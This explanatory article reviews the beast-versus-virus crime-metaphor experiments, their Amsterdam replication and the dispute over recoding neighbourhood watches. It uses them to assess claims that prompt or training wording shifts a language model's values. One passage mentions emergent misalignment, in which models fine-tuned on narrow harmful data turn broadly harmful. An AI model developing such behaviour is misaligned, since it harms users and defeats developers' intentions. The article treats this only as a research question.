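# What replications of metaphor-framing studies teach about claims that wording shifts an AI model's values

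## What is metaphor framing, and what would it mean for wording to shift a model's values?

Metaphor framing means describing an issue as if it were something else, and so suggesting what people should do about it. For example, calling crime a beast suggests hunting and cages, while calling it a virus suggests looking for causes and preventing its spread. For decades, psychologists, linguists and political scientists have tested whether such wordings change readers' opinions. Computer scientists now ask the same question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from human writing. Some researchers report that metaphors and other wording choices, in the prompt a user types or in the text a model learns from, change the model's judgments and even its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers and users intend.

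### Thinking through metaphors

A metaphor describes one thing, the target domain, in terms of another, the source domain. In "crime is a virus", crime is the target and viruses are the source. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphor is part of thought and not only of language. Their best-known example is ARGUMENT IS WAR, written in capitals because it names an idea rather than a particular phrase. English speakers attack a position, shoot down a claim, and win or lose a dispute. Lakoff and Johnson held that people talk this way because they conceive of arguing as a kind of fight, with an opponent, a strategy and ground to gain. In a culture that conceived of argument as a dance, people would argue so differently that an outsider would probably not recognise it as arguing.

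The thesis that people understand abstract things largely through more concrete ones is called conceptual metaphor theory. It bears on policy because every metaphor highlights some aspects of its subject and hides others. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, pointed out that speaking of ideas as people highlights their birth, growth and death, while speaking of them as commodities highlights their price. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, give a political example in which someone who thinks of economic trouble as weather should conclude that nobody can control it, while someone who thinks of it as a disease should expect politicians to find a cure.

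Lakoff and Johnson rested their case mainly on how people talk, but people may say "attack a position" out of habit, without reasoning about war. It is also hard to tell from the words alone which source domain a speaker is drawing on. The essay *Argument is War* is subtitled "Or is it a Game of Chess?", and "attack", "defence" and "strategy" suit chess as well as war. To test whether a metaphor affects reasoning, a researcher has to change the metaphor, hold the rest of the text constant and measure what readers then think. Critics had complained that little work of this kind existed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) responded with the beast and virus experiments on crime policy, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*.

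Findings about metaphor framing vary with the method used. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review of 109 studies, compared analyses of political texts with experiments that measured people's responses. The text analyses typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor, more so than the experiments did. Part of the difference may come from the material, since the text analyses covered more negative and more extreme metaphors. Still, analysing what a metaphor suggests does not show how readers respond to it.

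### Three kinds of framing

The word "frame" has several meanings in this literature. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes frames in communication (the words and images a speaker uses) from frames in thought (what a person considers relevant). A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame changes the listener's. Researchers can infer different things about the listener from such an effect, depending on how the two versions of the message differ.

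Two wordings may be logically equivalent. "70% of patients survive" and "30% of patients die" report the same fact. In the standard experiment, which Druckman recounts, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In that version, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read the same options described as deaths, so that either 400 would die for certain or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group chose the certain programme. This looks inconsistent, and it violates what theorists call preference invariance, the requirement that preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of a question's wording.

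Emphasis works differently, by directing attention to different considerations rather than stating one fact in two ways. A newspaper can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Advocates can describe spending on the poor as a chance for people to get ahead or as a cause of higher taxes. Each consideration may be relevant, so a reader who reaches a different view after each description has not contradicted herself.

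Metaphor framing is closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing. "Crime is a beast" and "crime is a virus" are not interchangeable descriptions, but neither openly lists a consideration or adds a fact about crime. They suggest different things because readers associate different things with beasts and viruses. A message can also follow a metaphor's logic without metaphorical words, as when a reporter covers an election purely as a contest with a leader and a laggard. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, treats framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. On that view, a reader who sees the word "beast" may infer that the writer, who presumably knows the city, thinks its criminals are dangerous. Similarly, if a user calls crime a beast, a language model trained to be helpful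 may treat the word as a clue to what the user believes or wants. So a different answer after a change of metaphor is not enough, alone, to show that a person reasoned badly or that a model is defective.

### Replication and the size of an effect

A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same materials and procedure on new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with other materials, for example a different metaphor for a different social problem. A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original result, but if a conceptual one fails, the original effect may still be real and confined to the text that produced it. Flusberg and colleagues note that later researchers have not consistently reproduced a well-known 1974 finding about wording. In that experiment, people watched films of car accidents and estimated how fast the cars were going when they hit each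 other. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed" and 31.8 when it used "contacted".

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not whether one exists. It may be a gap in percentage points or Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of about 0.2 small. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

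A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has measured an effect. The procedure for calculating a 95% interval captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Suppose 60 of 100 people who read one text favour more prisons, against 50 of 100 who read another. The gap is 10 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24, so the data are consistent with both a large effect and no effect. With 1,000 readers in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points. Because this interval excludes zero, researchers would call the difference statistically significant.

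Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the true percentages in two groups are 60 and 50, a study with 100 readers per group will reach significance only about three times in ten. Reaching the usual 80% power takes nearly 400 readers per group. A small replication that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against an effect. Small studies can also exaggerate an effect. With 100 readers per group, only an observed gap of roughly 14 points or more is significant, so every significant result overstates a true gap of 10. Journals make this worse when they prefer positive findings, so Brugman and colleagues searched dissertations and conference papers as well as journals.

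### Four claims about models

The claim that wording changes a model's values can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another. To distinguish them, suppose a school district asks a model whether to spend its spare money on officers who fine the parents of truants or on mentors for the pupils. One version of the prompt opens with "Truancy is an enemy attacking our schools", and the neutral control opens with "Truancy is a problem in our schools". The prompts are otherwise identical, which makes them a wording pair.

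The most modest claim is that the reworded prompt changes this one answer. If it is true, the model will recommend officers more often after the "enemy" sentence, say in 45 runs of 100 instead of 30. Testing this takes many runs of each version, because models answer partly at random. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same items five times each, at a setting meant to keep randomness low. On a subjective task, predicting emoji, more than half of the items got inconsistent answers even though the wording stayed the same. Even if the claim about truancy is true, it doesn't show that a prompt with "foe" instead of "enemy" would have the same effect, let alone that the wording would change answers to a question about litter.

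It takes more to show that the frame changes judgments across many questions. Then the model should also lean towards punishment when prompts call litter, tax evasion or doping in sport an enemy, and the lean should have the direction that the metaphor suggests. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, draw the necessary distinction in a study of differently slanted instructions. Their measure of sensitivity is the share of items on which the model gives different answers under different prompts. Their measure of bias shift is directional. Carried over to the truancy case, it would be

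bias shift = P(officers | "enemy" prompt) − P(officers | neutral prompt),

or 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 with the figures above. If a metaphor turned twenty answers towards punishment and twenty others away from it, sensitivity would be high and the bias shift across the whole set would be zero. Nor can a researcher make up for a lack of questions with more runs. Ten thousand runs of the truancy prompt measure the response to that prompt very precisely, and the number of questions is still one.

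In both of these cases, the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so the metaphor doesn't affect a new conversation that leaves it out. An operator could create a lasting effect by placing the "enemy" sentence before every conversation, but deleting the sentence would end the effect.

Training does change the parameters, so a claim that wording in training data changes later behaviour needs a different experiment. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model, which means training them further on a smaller set of texts. Both copies would get the same articles about schools, except that one set would call truancy an enemy and the other would call it a problem. Both would then get the neutral prompt. If the claim is right, the copy trained on the "enemy" articles will recommend officers more often, even though the prompt contains no metaphor. In *Metaphors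 are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this type about emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear in a model fine-tuned only on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

There is little doubt that training data can change a model's opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on each of two popular datasets and asked it questions such as whether to stop immigration. The average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and by 0.01 after training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. But the datasets differ in subject matter, length and much else, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to wording.

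The most ambitious claim is that wording changes a model's lasting values. Here, a value shift means a change in a model's judgments that holds across questions, wordings and settings, not just in the answer to one prompt. In the invented case, the copy with the "enemy" articles would have to favour punishment for truants and for other rule-breakers too, whether the user asks for one word or an essay, and still do so after further training on unrelated text. Existing definitions are similar. Bhatia and colleagues call the position in a single response a stance, and define a value on a topic as the average of stances over many prompts; they used 50 questions per topic and five responses to each. Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as the stable preferences behind its subjective judgments in diverse contexts. The format of the answer is one of those contexts. *Do Language Models Think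 Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that researchers infer from a model's short answers and those they infer from its long ones, so a shift on a multiple-choice test might not appear in ordinary conversation.

These definitions create a problem for prompt studies. If a model's recommendation flips whenever the metaphor does, the natural conclusion is that the model had no stable preference on truancy for the metaphor to shift. Zhang and colleagues find that models' answers vary from run to run around a centre that resists correction, which offers a way to reconcile variable answers with a stable value. On this view, a prompt that pushes one answer to the edge of its usual range has not changed a value. A value shift would move the centre, and to detect it a researcher must average over many wordings both before and after the intervention.

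### Why experiments on people matter here

Work on language models often starts from the human experiments. *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP* (2020), a paper on how computers process language, cites the beast and virus result as an established finding. Hu and colleagues open by stating that earlier research has shown metaphors to influence human decisions, and use the beast and the virus as their example. They cite Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 and 2013 crime studies and repeat two of the original qualifications, that the metaphor must apply to the issue and that it must come before the evidence. Their reference list contains no failed replication and no meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Yet other researchers had returned to the crime experiments well before Hu and colleagues' paper, beginning with follow-ups such as *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence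 Reasoning?*, and later studies include failures to replicate and small average effects.

None of this settles what models do. A model learns from text alone and might associate "beast" with cages more strongly than any human reader does, or the word might not affect it at all. Flusberg and Holmes (2024), in *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, gave models a range of framing materials adapted from research on people and found some of the human effects but not others. Replications with human readers therefore cannot support or refute a finding about a model. The human experiments are still a useful precedent, because many of the model studies share their basic design, a small change of wording followed by a question about what to do, and researchers have been trying to replicate them for more than a decade.

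## What did the original crime experiments find?

Before testing any metaphors, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, psychologists then at Stanford University, asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal beast or virus. People who imagined a wild beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. People who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, stop it spreading and teach residents better hygiene. The experiments then tested whether readers would apply these plans to crime.

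### The Addison report

In the first experiment, 485 students at Stanford and the University of California, Merced, read a short report about crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the report was the same for both groups and consisted mostly of statistics. Reported crimes had risen from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote, in their own words, what Addison needed to do to reduce crime.

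Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties, new jails) and reform (finding root causes, fixing the economy, improving education). An answer that stressed both equally counted as half a point for each. The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of .75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The analysis excluded the thirty answers that contained no suggestion.

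Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group, so most students wanted it whichever metaphor they read. Calculated from the response counts, the gap is about 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 to 26. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but its size is uncertain.

### One word, and where it stands

The other four experiments ran online, with paid participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. These experiments used a new report in which a single word set the metaphor: "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", or the same sentence with "virus" instead of "beast".

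| 2011 experiment | Usable answers | Enforcement, "beast" group | Enforcement, "virus" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Metaphor in several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2. One-word metaphor in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3. Synonym task, then a report without the metaphor | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4. One-word metaphor first, choice of what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5. One-word metaphor last, choice of what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

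The gap was as large as before with a single word. Many people had suggested only "more police", which was ambiguous because police officers deter crime and advise young people as well as make arrests. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had therefore included a follow-up question about the role of a police officer in Addison. After coders used it to re-sort these answers, enforcement stood at 59% in the beast group and 37% in the virus group, a gap of 22 points.

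The two versions differed in only one word, but the rest of the text reinforced that word. Addison had once been "in good shape, with no obvious vulnerabilities", until its "defense systems" weakened and it "succumbed to crime". As *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* points out, these phrases are metaphors too, and most of them fit both an infection and an attack by a beast. The experiment therefore does not show that a single metaphor would have the same effect in an otherwise literal text.

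The synonym experiment tested a simpler explanation, that the word "beast" brings hunting and cages to mind whatever it describes, and that these associations influence the answers. People gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" (most often "animal" or "disease") and then read a report that began "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison". The two groups' suggestions did not differ. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works by organising how readers understand the problem, not through loose word association. But the confidence interval runs from about −14 to +12 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest priming effect.

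In the information-seeking experiment, readers chose one of four things to investigate before advising the city: education and youth programmes, the economy, the police force, or prisons and punishment. If a metaphor only affects which solution comes to mind first, showing readers a full list should remove its effect. The list made reform more popular overall, but an 18-point gap between the metaphors remained. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that a metaphor's influence could grow over time if people keep looking for information that fits it, but they measured only one choice and so did not test this.

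The last experiment repeated that task with the metaphor at the end of the report. If a metaphor simply activates a stored set of ideas, it should work best there, because it is still fresh when readers reach the question. But it would come too late if it works by changing how people read what follows. The gap disappeared, and the beast group chose enforcement slightly less often than the virus group. The interval for the difference ran from about −19 to +9 points, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of 18 points but consistent with a small one. The result fits the idea that readers interpret "vulnerabilities" and "defense systems" differently when they already have a beast or a virus in mind, but none of the five experiments measured how readers understood those phrases.

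### Choosing from a list of policies

People rarely invent crime policy from scratch. They compare proposals, and a metaphor that affects the first idea to come to mind might not affect which proposal they prefer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave readers of the one-word report a set of policies to rank. The full set had five options:

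- more street patrols
- longer prison sentences
- education reform and after-school programmes
- welfare programmes and job creation
- neighbourhood watches and community outreach

A separate group of 35 people rated each option from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement). Patrols and prison sentences scored above 85, while education and welfare scored around 20. Neighbourhood watches scored 59. The researchers counted them as enforcement but later revised that decision for newer data.

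One of the paper's four experiments checked the materials. Its 226 participants learned that one city official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, then guessed which policy each supported. About 87% thought the official who called crime a beast supported an enforcement policy, and 40% thought the same of the official who called it a virus. So people can work out what the metaphors suggest when they see them side by side.

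In the other three experiments, with 939 people in all, each person read only one metaphor. Enforcement was the top choice of 42% of the beast group and 31% of the virus group, and the gap was similar in each experiment, at 10, 13 and 11 points. Overall support for enforcement varied much more. It was 19% in the experiment with four options, which left out neighbourhood watches, and 76% and 39% in the two with five. Thibodeau and Boroditsky attributed the variation to the extra option and to more conservative participants. Neither explains the difference between 76% and 39%, because both experiments offered the same five policies and the one with less support for enforcement had the larger share of Republicans. The two experiments also differed in procedure, with people dragging their choices into a box in one and reordering a list in the other. Something other than the metaphor produced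 this 37-point difference, which is more than three times the overall 11-point gap between the metaphor groups.

The researchers later expressed the effect as Cohen's *w*, which measures how far a table of counts departs from the counts expected if the metaphor made no difference:

w = √(χ² / N)

Here *N* is the number of answers and χ² (chi-square) is the usual test statistic for such a table. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, report *w* values of .17 and .15 for the five-option version. The tests of enforcement against reform in the 2013 paper give slightly lower values for the same two experiments, .15 and .11. By convention, a *w* of .1 is small and .3 is medium, so all four effects are at the small end of the scale.

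### What does "covertly" mean?

The claim that metaphors work covertly began with a question in the 2011 experiments about which part of the report had most influenced participants. In the first experiment, only 15 of the 485 students (3%) underlined the metaphor, and the great majority underlined the statistics. In the later experiments that included a metaphor, between 7% and 15% of participants named it. Excluding these people did not change the results.

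This is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it seems. The question asked only for the main influence, and a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 is a good reason to want more police. A student could correctly name the statistics even if the metaphor had also changed their answer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also acknowledged that people may have cited the statistics to appear rational.

The 2013 experiments that asked people to rank five policies also tested whether they remembered the metaphor. After the ranking, people filled in the blank in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". The researchers accepted related words such as "disease" or "predator", and 47% of people answered correctly. Among those who remembered the metaphor, 54% had chosen a policy that matched it, compared with 56% of those who had forgotten it. A metaphor can apparently affect readers' choices even if they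 can't recall it a few moments later.

But a reader can notice a word, use it and then forget it, so forgetting does not show that the influence was unconscious. The comparison between those who remembered the metaphor and those who forgot it is also imprecise. If the metaphor had no effect, about 50% of choices would match it, so the whole effect is only about five points. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is at least eight points either way, so the test could have missed a much larger effect in one group than in the other.

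### Metaphor against party

Thibodeau and Boroditsky compared the size of the metaphor's effect with the difference between political groups. Across the four online experiments of 2011, enforcement made up 48% of Republicans' answers and 40% of those from Democrats and Independents. The metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, more than twice that 8-point gap.

This comparison of the metaphor's effect with the party gap favours the metaphor. The party gap comes from all four experiments, but the metaphor's figures come only from the two in which it had an effect, and its 22 points depend on the re-sorted police answers. In the 2013 data, the party gap was instead about twice the metaphor's 11 points, with 55% of Republicans choosing enforcement first, against 33% of Independents and 32% of Democrats.

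Republicans also seemed to respond less to the metaphor. In the two 2011 experiments, 49% of their answers matched the frame they had read, about what chance would produce, compared with 63% for everyone else. In 2013 the beast metaphor made Democrats and Independents 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement, and Republicans 3 points less likely. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suspected that this was because Republicans had firmer views on crime, not because they resist framing in general. Because the 2013 experiments included only 155 Republicans, the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers added the earlier data.

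### Which metaphor moved anyone?

Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the wording. This supports the conclusion that people answer differently after "beast" than after "virus", but it does not show that calling crime a beast makes people more punitive. Suppose 65% of the students in the first experiment would have favoured enforcement after reading a report with no metaphor. Then "beast" raised support by 9 points, to 74%, and "virus" lowered it by 9, to 56%. If the no-metaphor figure were 74%, only "virus" would have had an effect, and if it were 80%, both metaphors would have reduced support for enforcement.

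Neither paper compared the metaphors with a neutral control or measured participants' opinions before they read the report. The closest to a baseline is the synonym experiment, where the report contained no metaphor and 64% favoured enforcement. That lies between the 71% and 54% in the one-word experiment, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to suggest that both metaphors had an influence. But the two experiments had separately recruited participants, and those in the synonym experiment had just been thinking about beasts or viruses. Given the response counts, neither metaphor's result is statistically significantly different from 64%.

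By 2015 Thibodeau and Boroditsky agreed that they could not tell from their results which metaphor was responsible. They also doubted that the obvious remedies would help. People who give an opinion before reading may stick to it for consistency, or guess that the experimenter wants them to change it. Raters also judged that the supposedly neutral word "problem" made crime seem less severe (58 on a 101-point scale) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78) did. These are good reasons to choose a baseline carefully, but a baseline is still needed to show that a particular metaphor changed people's views.

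### From Addison to metaphors in general

Every experiment in both papers compared beast and virus metaphors for crime in Addison, so the results cannot show what effects other metaphors would have, or what effects metaphors would have on other issues. Thibodeau and Boroditsky nevertheless drew general conclusions, writing in the 2011 abstract that metaphors have "profound influences on how we conceptualize and act" on important issues in society.

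Press coverage claimed more than the paper did and left out some details. Stanford's news release, *Study shows how metaphors shape the debate about crime fighting* (2011), described the metaphor as working regardless of political persuasion, although the paper had found Republicans less affected. It also paired the percentages from the one-word experiment with the 485 students from the first experiment. National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* called metaphors "mind-changing tools", but the experiments didn't measure opinions before reading, so they couldn't show whether any individual reader had changed their mind. Gizmodo's *This study shows how a good metaphor can change the world* reported that people who read about a virus were likely to recommend social reform. In the first two experiments, where people proposed their own solutions, most of those readers had recommended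 enforcement.

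## Did the crime result replicate?

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* followed up the 2013 study in which people ranked five crime policies after reading that crime was a beast or a virus. Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers of VU University Amsterdam ran four experiments with the Addison report in 2013 and 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. In a 2015 reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reanalysed some of the Amsterdam data, reported two new experiments, and concluded that the effect had replicated. Much of the disagreement is about whether neighbourhood watches, one of the five policies, count as enforcement or reform.

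### The Amsterdam experiments

Steen and colleagues made three changes to the design. They added a neutral control, "Crime is a problem ravaging the city of Addison", to test whether either metaphor changed people's policy rankings compared with a plain description. They also wrote a second version of the report without the other metaphors that might support "beast" or "virus". In this version, Addison had been "secure, with no risks of decline" instead of "in good shape, with no obvious vulnerabilities". In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies both before and after reading the report.

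The researchers predicted that "beast" would move readers towards enforcement and "virus" towards reform, with "problem" in between. They expected the choice of word to make a larger difference in the original text than in the more literal one.

The first experiment was in Dutch. The researchers set the story in Almere, a real city, and scaled down the figures, because the Netherlands is so small that readers would have known of any town with such a crime wave. The second experiment used English and Addison again, with Americans from Mechanical Turk. In the third, participants did no ranking before reading, in case it influenced their ranking afterwards. The fourth repeated this shorter design with about four times as many people.

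The table shows the share of people who put an enforcement policy first after reading the original text. Patrols, prison sentences and neighbourhood watches count as enforcement, as they did in the 2013 paper.

| Amsterdam experiment | People in all six versions | "Beast" | "Virus" | "Problem" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dutch, set in Almere | 253 | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| 2. American, ranking before and after | 259 | 57% | 62% | 69% |
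| 3. American, ranking after only | 252 | 61% | 55% | 64% |
| 4. As experiment 3, but larger | 1,026 | 52% | 58% | 56% |

"Beast" readers chose enforcement less often than "problem" readers in all four experiments, and less often than "virus" readers in three, but chance could easily produce gaps of this size. The main analysis combined each person's top two policies into a score from 0 to 2, and a second analysis used only the first choice, as the 2013 paper had done. Neither showed an effect of the frame, and the more literal text made no difference either. Because the metaphors had no detectable effect even in the original text, these experiments could not show whether supporting metaphors strengthen a frame. *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) examined that question with longer chains of metaphor.

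Reading the report seemed to change people's views, whichever frame it used. The share of people who put enforcement first rose from 58% before reading to 80% afterwards in the Dutch experiment, and from 34% to 58% in the American one. Steen and colleagues concluded that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement.

However, the experiments do not isolate reading the report as the cause of the change in rankings. The first ranking concerned crime in the country's top ten cities, and the second concerned one city where crime was rising fast, so people were answering different questions. No group ranked the policies twice without reading the report in between. One of the paper's reviewers also pointed out that the report describes a sudden outbreak of crime, for which enforcement may be the more sensible response.

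### What the experiments could have missed

Steen and colleagues calculated that each of their first three experiments had a power of at least .95 to detect a medium-sized effect of the frame. For a small effect, which they defined as a Cohen's *f* of .10 (a *d* of 0.2 for two equal groups), the power was only .27 or .28. If the true effect was small, each experiment would miss it nearly three times in four, and all three would miss it about 38% of the time.

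The fourth experiment needed at least 967 people for 80% power, so it was much larger than the earlier ones. But its 1,026 participants were split among six versions of the report, and only 350 read the original text with "beast" or "virus". A comparison of that size has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an 11-point gap, which was the overall result in 2013.

Even so, the fourth experiment provides some evidence against the original finding. Of the 178 people who read the original text with "beast", 92 (51.7%) put enforcement first, compared with 100 of the 172 (58.1%) who read it with "virus". The beast group's share was 6.5 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17 points lower to 4 points higher. This interval excludes the 11-point lead that the beast group had in 2013, provided that neighbourhood watches count as enforcement.

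### A policy that changed sides

In the 2013 paper's norming study (a survey of how people understand an experiment's materials), 35 raters scored neighbourhood watches at 58.7 out of 100, slightly on the enforcement side. For their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky put the same question to 242 people, and the average fell to 36.7. Ratings of the other four policies barely changed. The researchers suggested that attitudes might have shifted because the economic crisis had eased and race and policing had become major news issues.

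The 242 people also picked the policy that best fitted each metaphor. They matched neighbourhood watches to "virus" more often than to "beast". Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified neighbourhood watches from enforcement to reform and analysed the data again.

The published figures for the fourth Amsterdam experiment imply that 45 of the 92 "beast" readers counted as choosing enforcement had chosen neighbourhood watches, as had 63 of the 100 "virus" readers. If neighbourhood watches are not counted as enforcement, the enforcement share is 47 of 178 in the beast group (26.4%) and 37 of 172 in the virus group (21.5%). Reclassifying the same answers this way puts the beast group 4.9 points ahead instead of 6.5 points behind.

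Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined these 350 people with 526 from their own new experiment, which used the same report and the same five policies but had no neutral control. The pooled first choices were as follows.

| First choice | "Beast" (423 people) | "Virus" (453 people) | Old coding | New coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% | Enforcement | Enforcement |
| Prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% | Enforcement | Enforcement |
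| Neighbourhood watches | 20.3% | 31.6% | Enforcement | Reform |
| Education | 21.7% | 21.0% | Reform | Reform |
| Welfare and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% | Reform | Reform |
| **All enforcement, old coding** | 54.4% | 61.1% | | |
| **All enforcement, new coding** | 34.0% | 29.6% | | |

In the researchers' models, the frame has a significant effect under both codings, but in opposite directions. People who read "virus" were more likely to choose enforcement if neighbourhood watches count as enforcement (*p* = .046), while people who read "beast" were more likely to choose it if neighbourhood watches count as reform (*p* = .041).

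### Is the new coding better?

There is a good case for recoding neighbourhood watches. If people now see them as community outreach, a 2011 survey is a poor reason to keep counting them as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had remarked in 2013 that this policy might be a more balanced option than patrols or prison. The newer ratings come from a larger group, surveyed within months of the choices they help to interpret. The choices also differ between the frames without any coding (*p* = .003 across all five policies), and most of that difference is in neighbourhood watches.

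The timing is a weakness, though. Steen and colleagues finished collecting their data in August 2014 and made them public. Thibodeau and Boroditsky write that these data allowed them to discover "an interesting new pattern", which they then followed up. *Metaphors Affect Reasoning* (Thibodeau, Iyiewaure and Boroditsky, 2015), a conference version of the reply, dates the new norming study to December. So the researchers probably knew which classification would favour their hypothesis before they asked anyone to rate the policies. The ratings could still have contradicted that hypothesis, so the argument is not circular, but nobody had fixed the coding in advance.

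The change in opinion is also less certain than it looks from the two averages. With only 35 raters, the confidence interval for the original average of 58.7 runs from about 50 to 68, so people may never have seen neighbourhood watches as clearly a form of enforcement. In 2014, people always matched the policies to the metaphors before rating them, which may have influenced the ratings. Their ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28.6 around an average of 36.7, so a sizeable minority probably still placed neighbourhood watches on the enforcement side.

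In the 2013 experiments, the metaphor's effect remained highly significant when Thibodeau and Boroditsky excluded everyone who had chosen neighbourhood watches. The same exclusion leaves no effect in the pooled 2014 data, where 42.7% of "beast" readers and 43.2% of "virus" readers chose enforcement. This check is imperfect, because the metaphor may itself have influenced who chose neighbourhood watches, but the policies whose meaning nobody disputes provide no support for the effect in those data.

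Each choice can also be scored by the policy's average rating, rather than by sorting the policies into two categories. Street patrols then score 86.9 and neighbourhood watches 36.7. With the 2014 ratings, the beast group averages 44.0 and the virus group 43.2. With the older ratings, the averages are 50.2 and 51.5. The margin of error is about 4 points in both cases, so the groups are practically equal. The contradictory results in the pooled data therefore come in large part from treating a policy in the middle of the scale as if it belonged at one end.

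Thibodeau and Boroditsky could answer that the enforcement scale is not quite the right measure. Their theory predicts that people choose policies that fit the metaphor, and a "virus" reader may like neighbourhood watches because outreach resembles disease prevention. That would explain the most striking difference in the table, but not the figures for the welfare and jobs policy. People in the matching task linked that policy most strongly with "virus", yet "beast" readers chose it more often than "virus" readers did.

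### Choosing the model after seeing the data

The coding was not the only decision that affected the result. The *p*-values of .046 and .041 come from logistic regressions, which estimate how several characteristics together change the odds that someone chooses enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky started with a model that included the frame, reading time, party, age, sex and education, along with interactions that allowed the frame's effect to vary with each of the other characteristics. In most of their analyses this came to 14 parameters. A stepwise procedure then added and removed terms in search of the lowest value of the Akaike information criterion:

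AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data. A lower value means a better trade-off between fit and simplicity.

Adjusting for a characteristic that strongly predicts views on crime, such as party, is reasonable. But the *p*-values in the selected model don't account for the search that produced it, so they tend to be too small.

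The search also changed what the frame's coefficient means. Under the old coding, the selected model included an interaction between the frame and age, so the coefficient of 0.958 for "virus" is the estimated effect on a reader aged zero. For a 33-year-old, about the average age, the estimate is 0.958 − 0.021 × 33, or roughly 0.27. Under the new coding, the procedure dropped that interaction and kept one between the frame and sex, so the significant coefficient of −0.474 is the estimated effect of "virus" on women. For men, the model adds 0.478, which brings the estimate almost to zero. The interaction is not significant (*p* = .116), so the data do not establish that the effect differs between men and women, but −0.474 is still not an estimate of the effect on everyone.

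When Thibodeau and Boroditsky analysed the Amsterdam data alone under the new coding, the procedure selected a third interaction, with reading time. Taken at face value, the significant effect in that model (*p* = .036) applies to someone who spent no time reading. The two published versions of the reply also give different results for the pooled data under the old coding. Thibodeau and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.031 (*p* = .031), while the journal version has 0.958 (*p* = .046).

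A plain comparison of the percentages avoids these complications. For the pooled data, it gives *p* ≈ .04 under the old coding, with "virus" readers favouring enforcement more, and *p* ≈ .16 under the new coding, with "beast" readers favouring it more. People in the newer experiment chose patrols and prison more often overall, and more of them had read "virus". Adjusting for these differences changes the *p*-values to about .05 and .11. The recoded data point in the direction that Thibodeau and Boroditsky predicted, but they are not statistically significant without the selected models.

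### Leaving neighbourhood watches out

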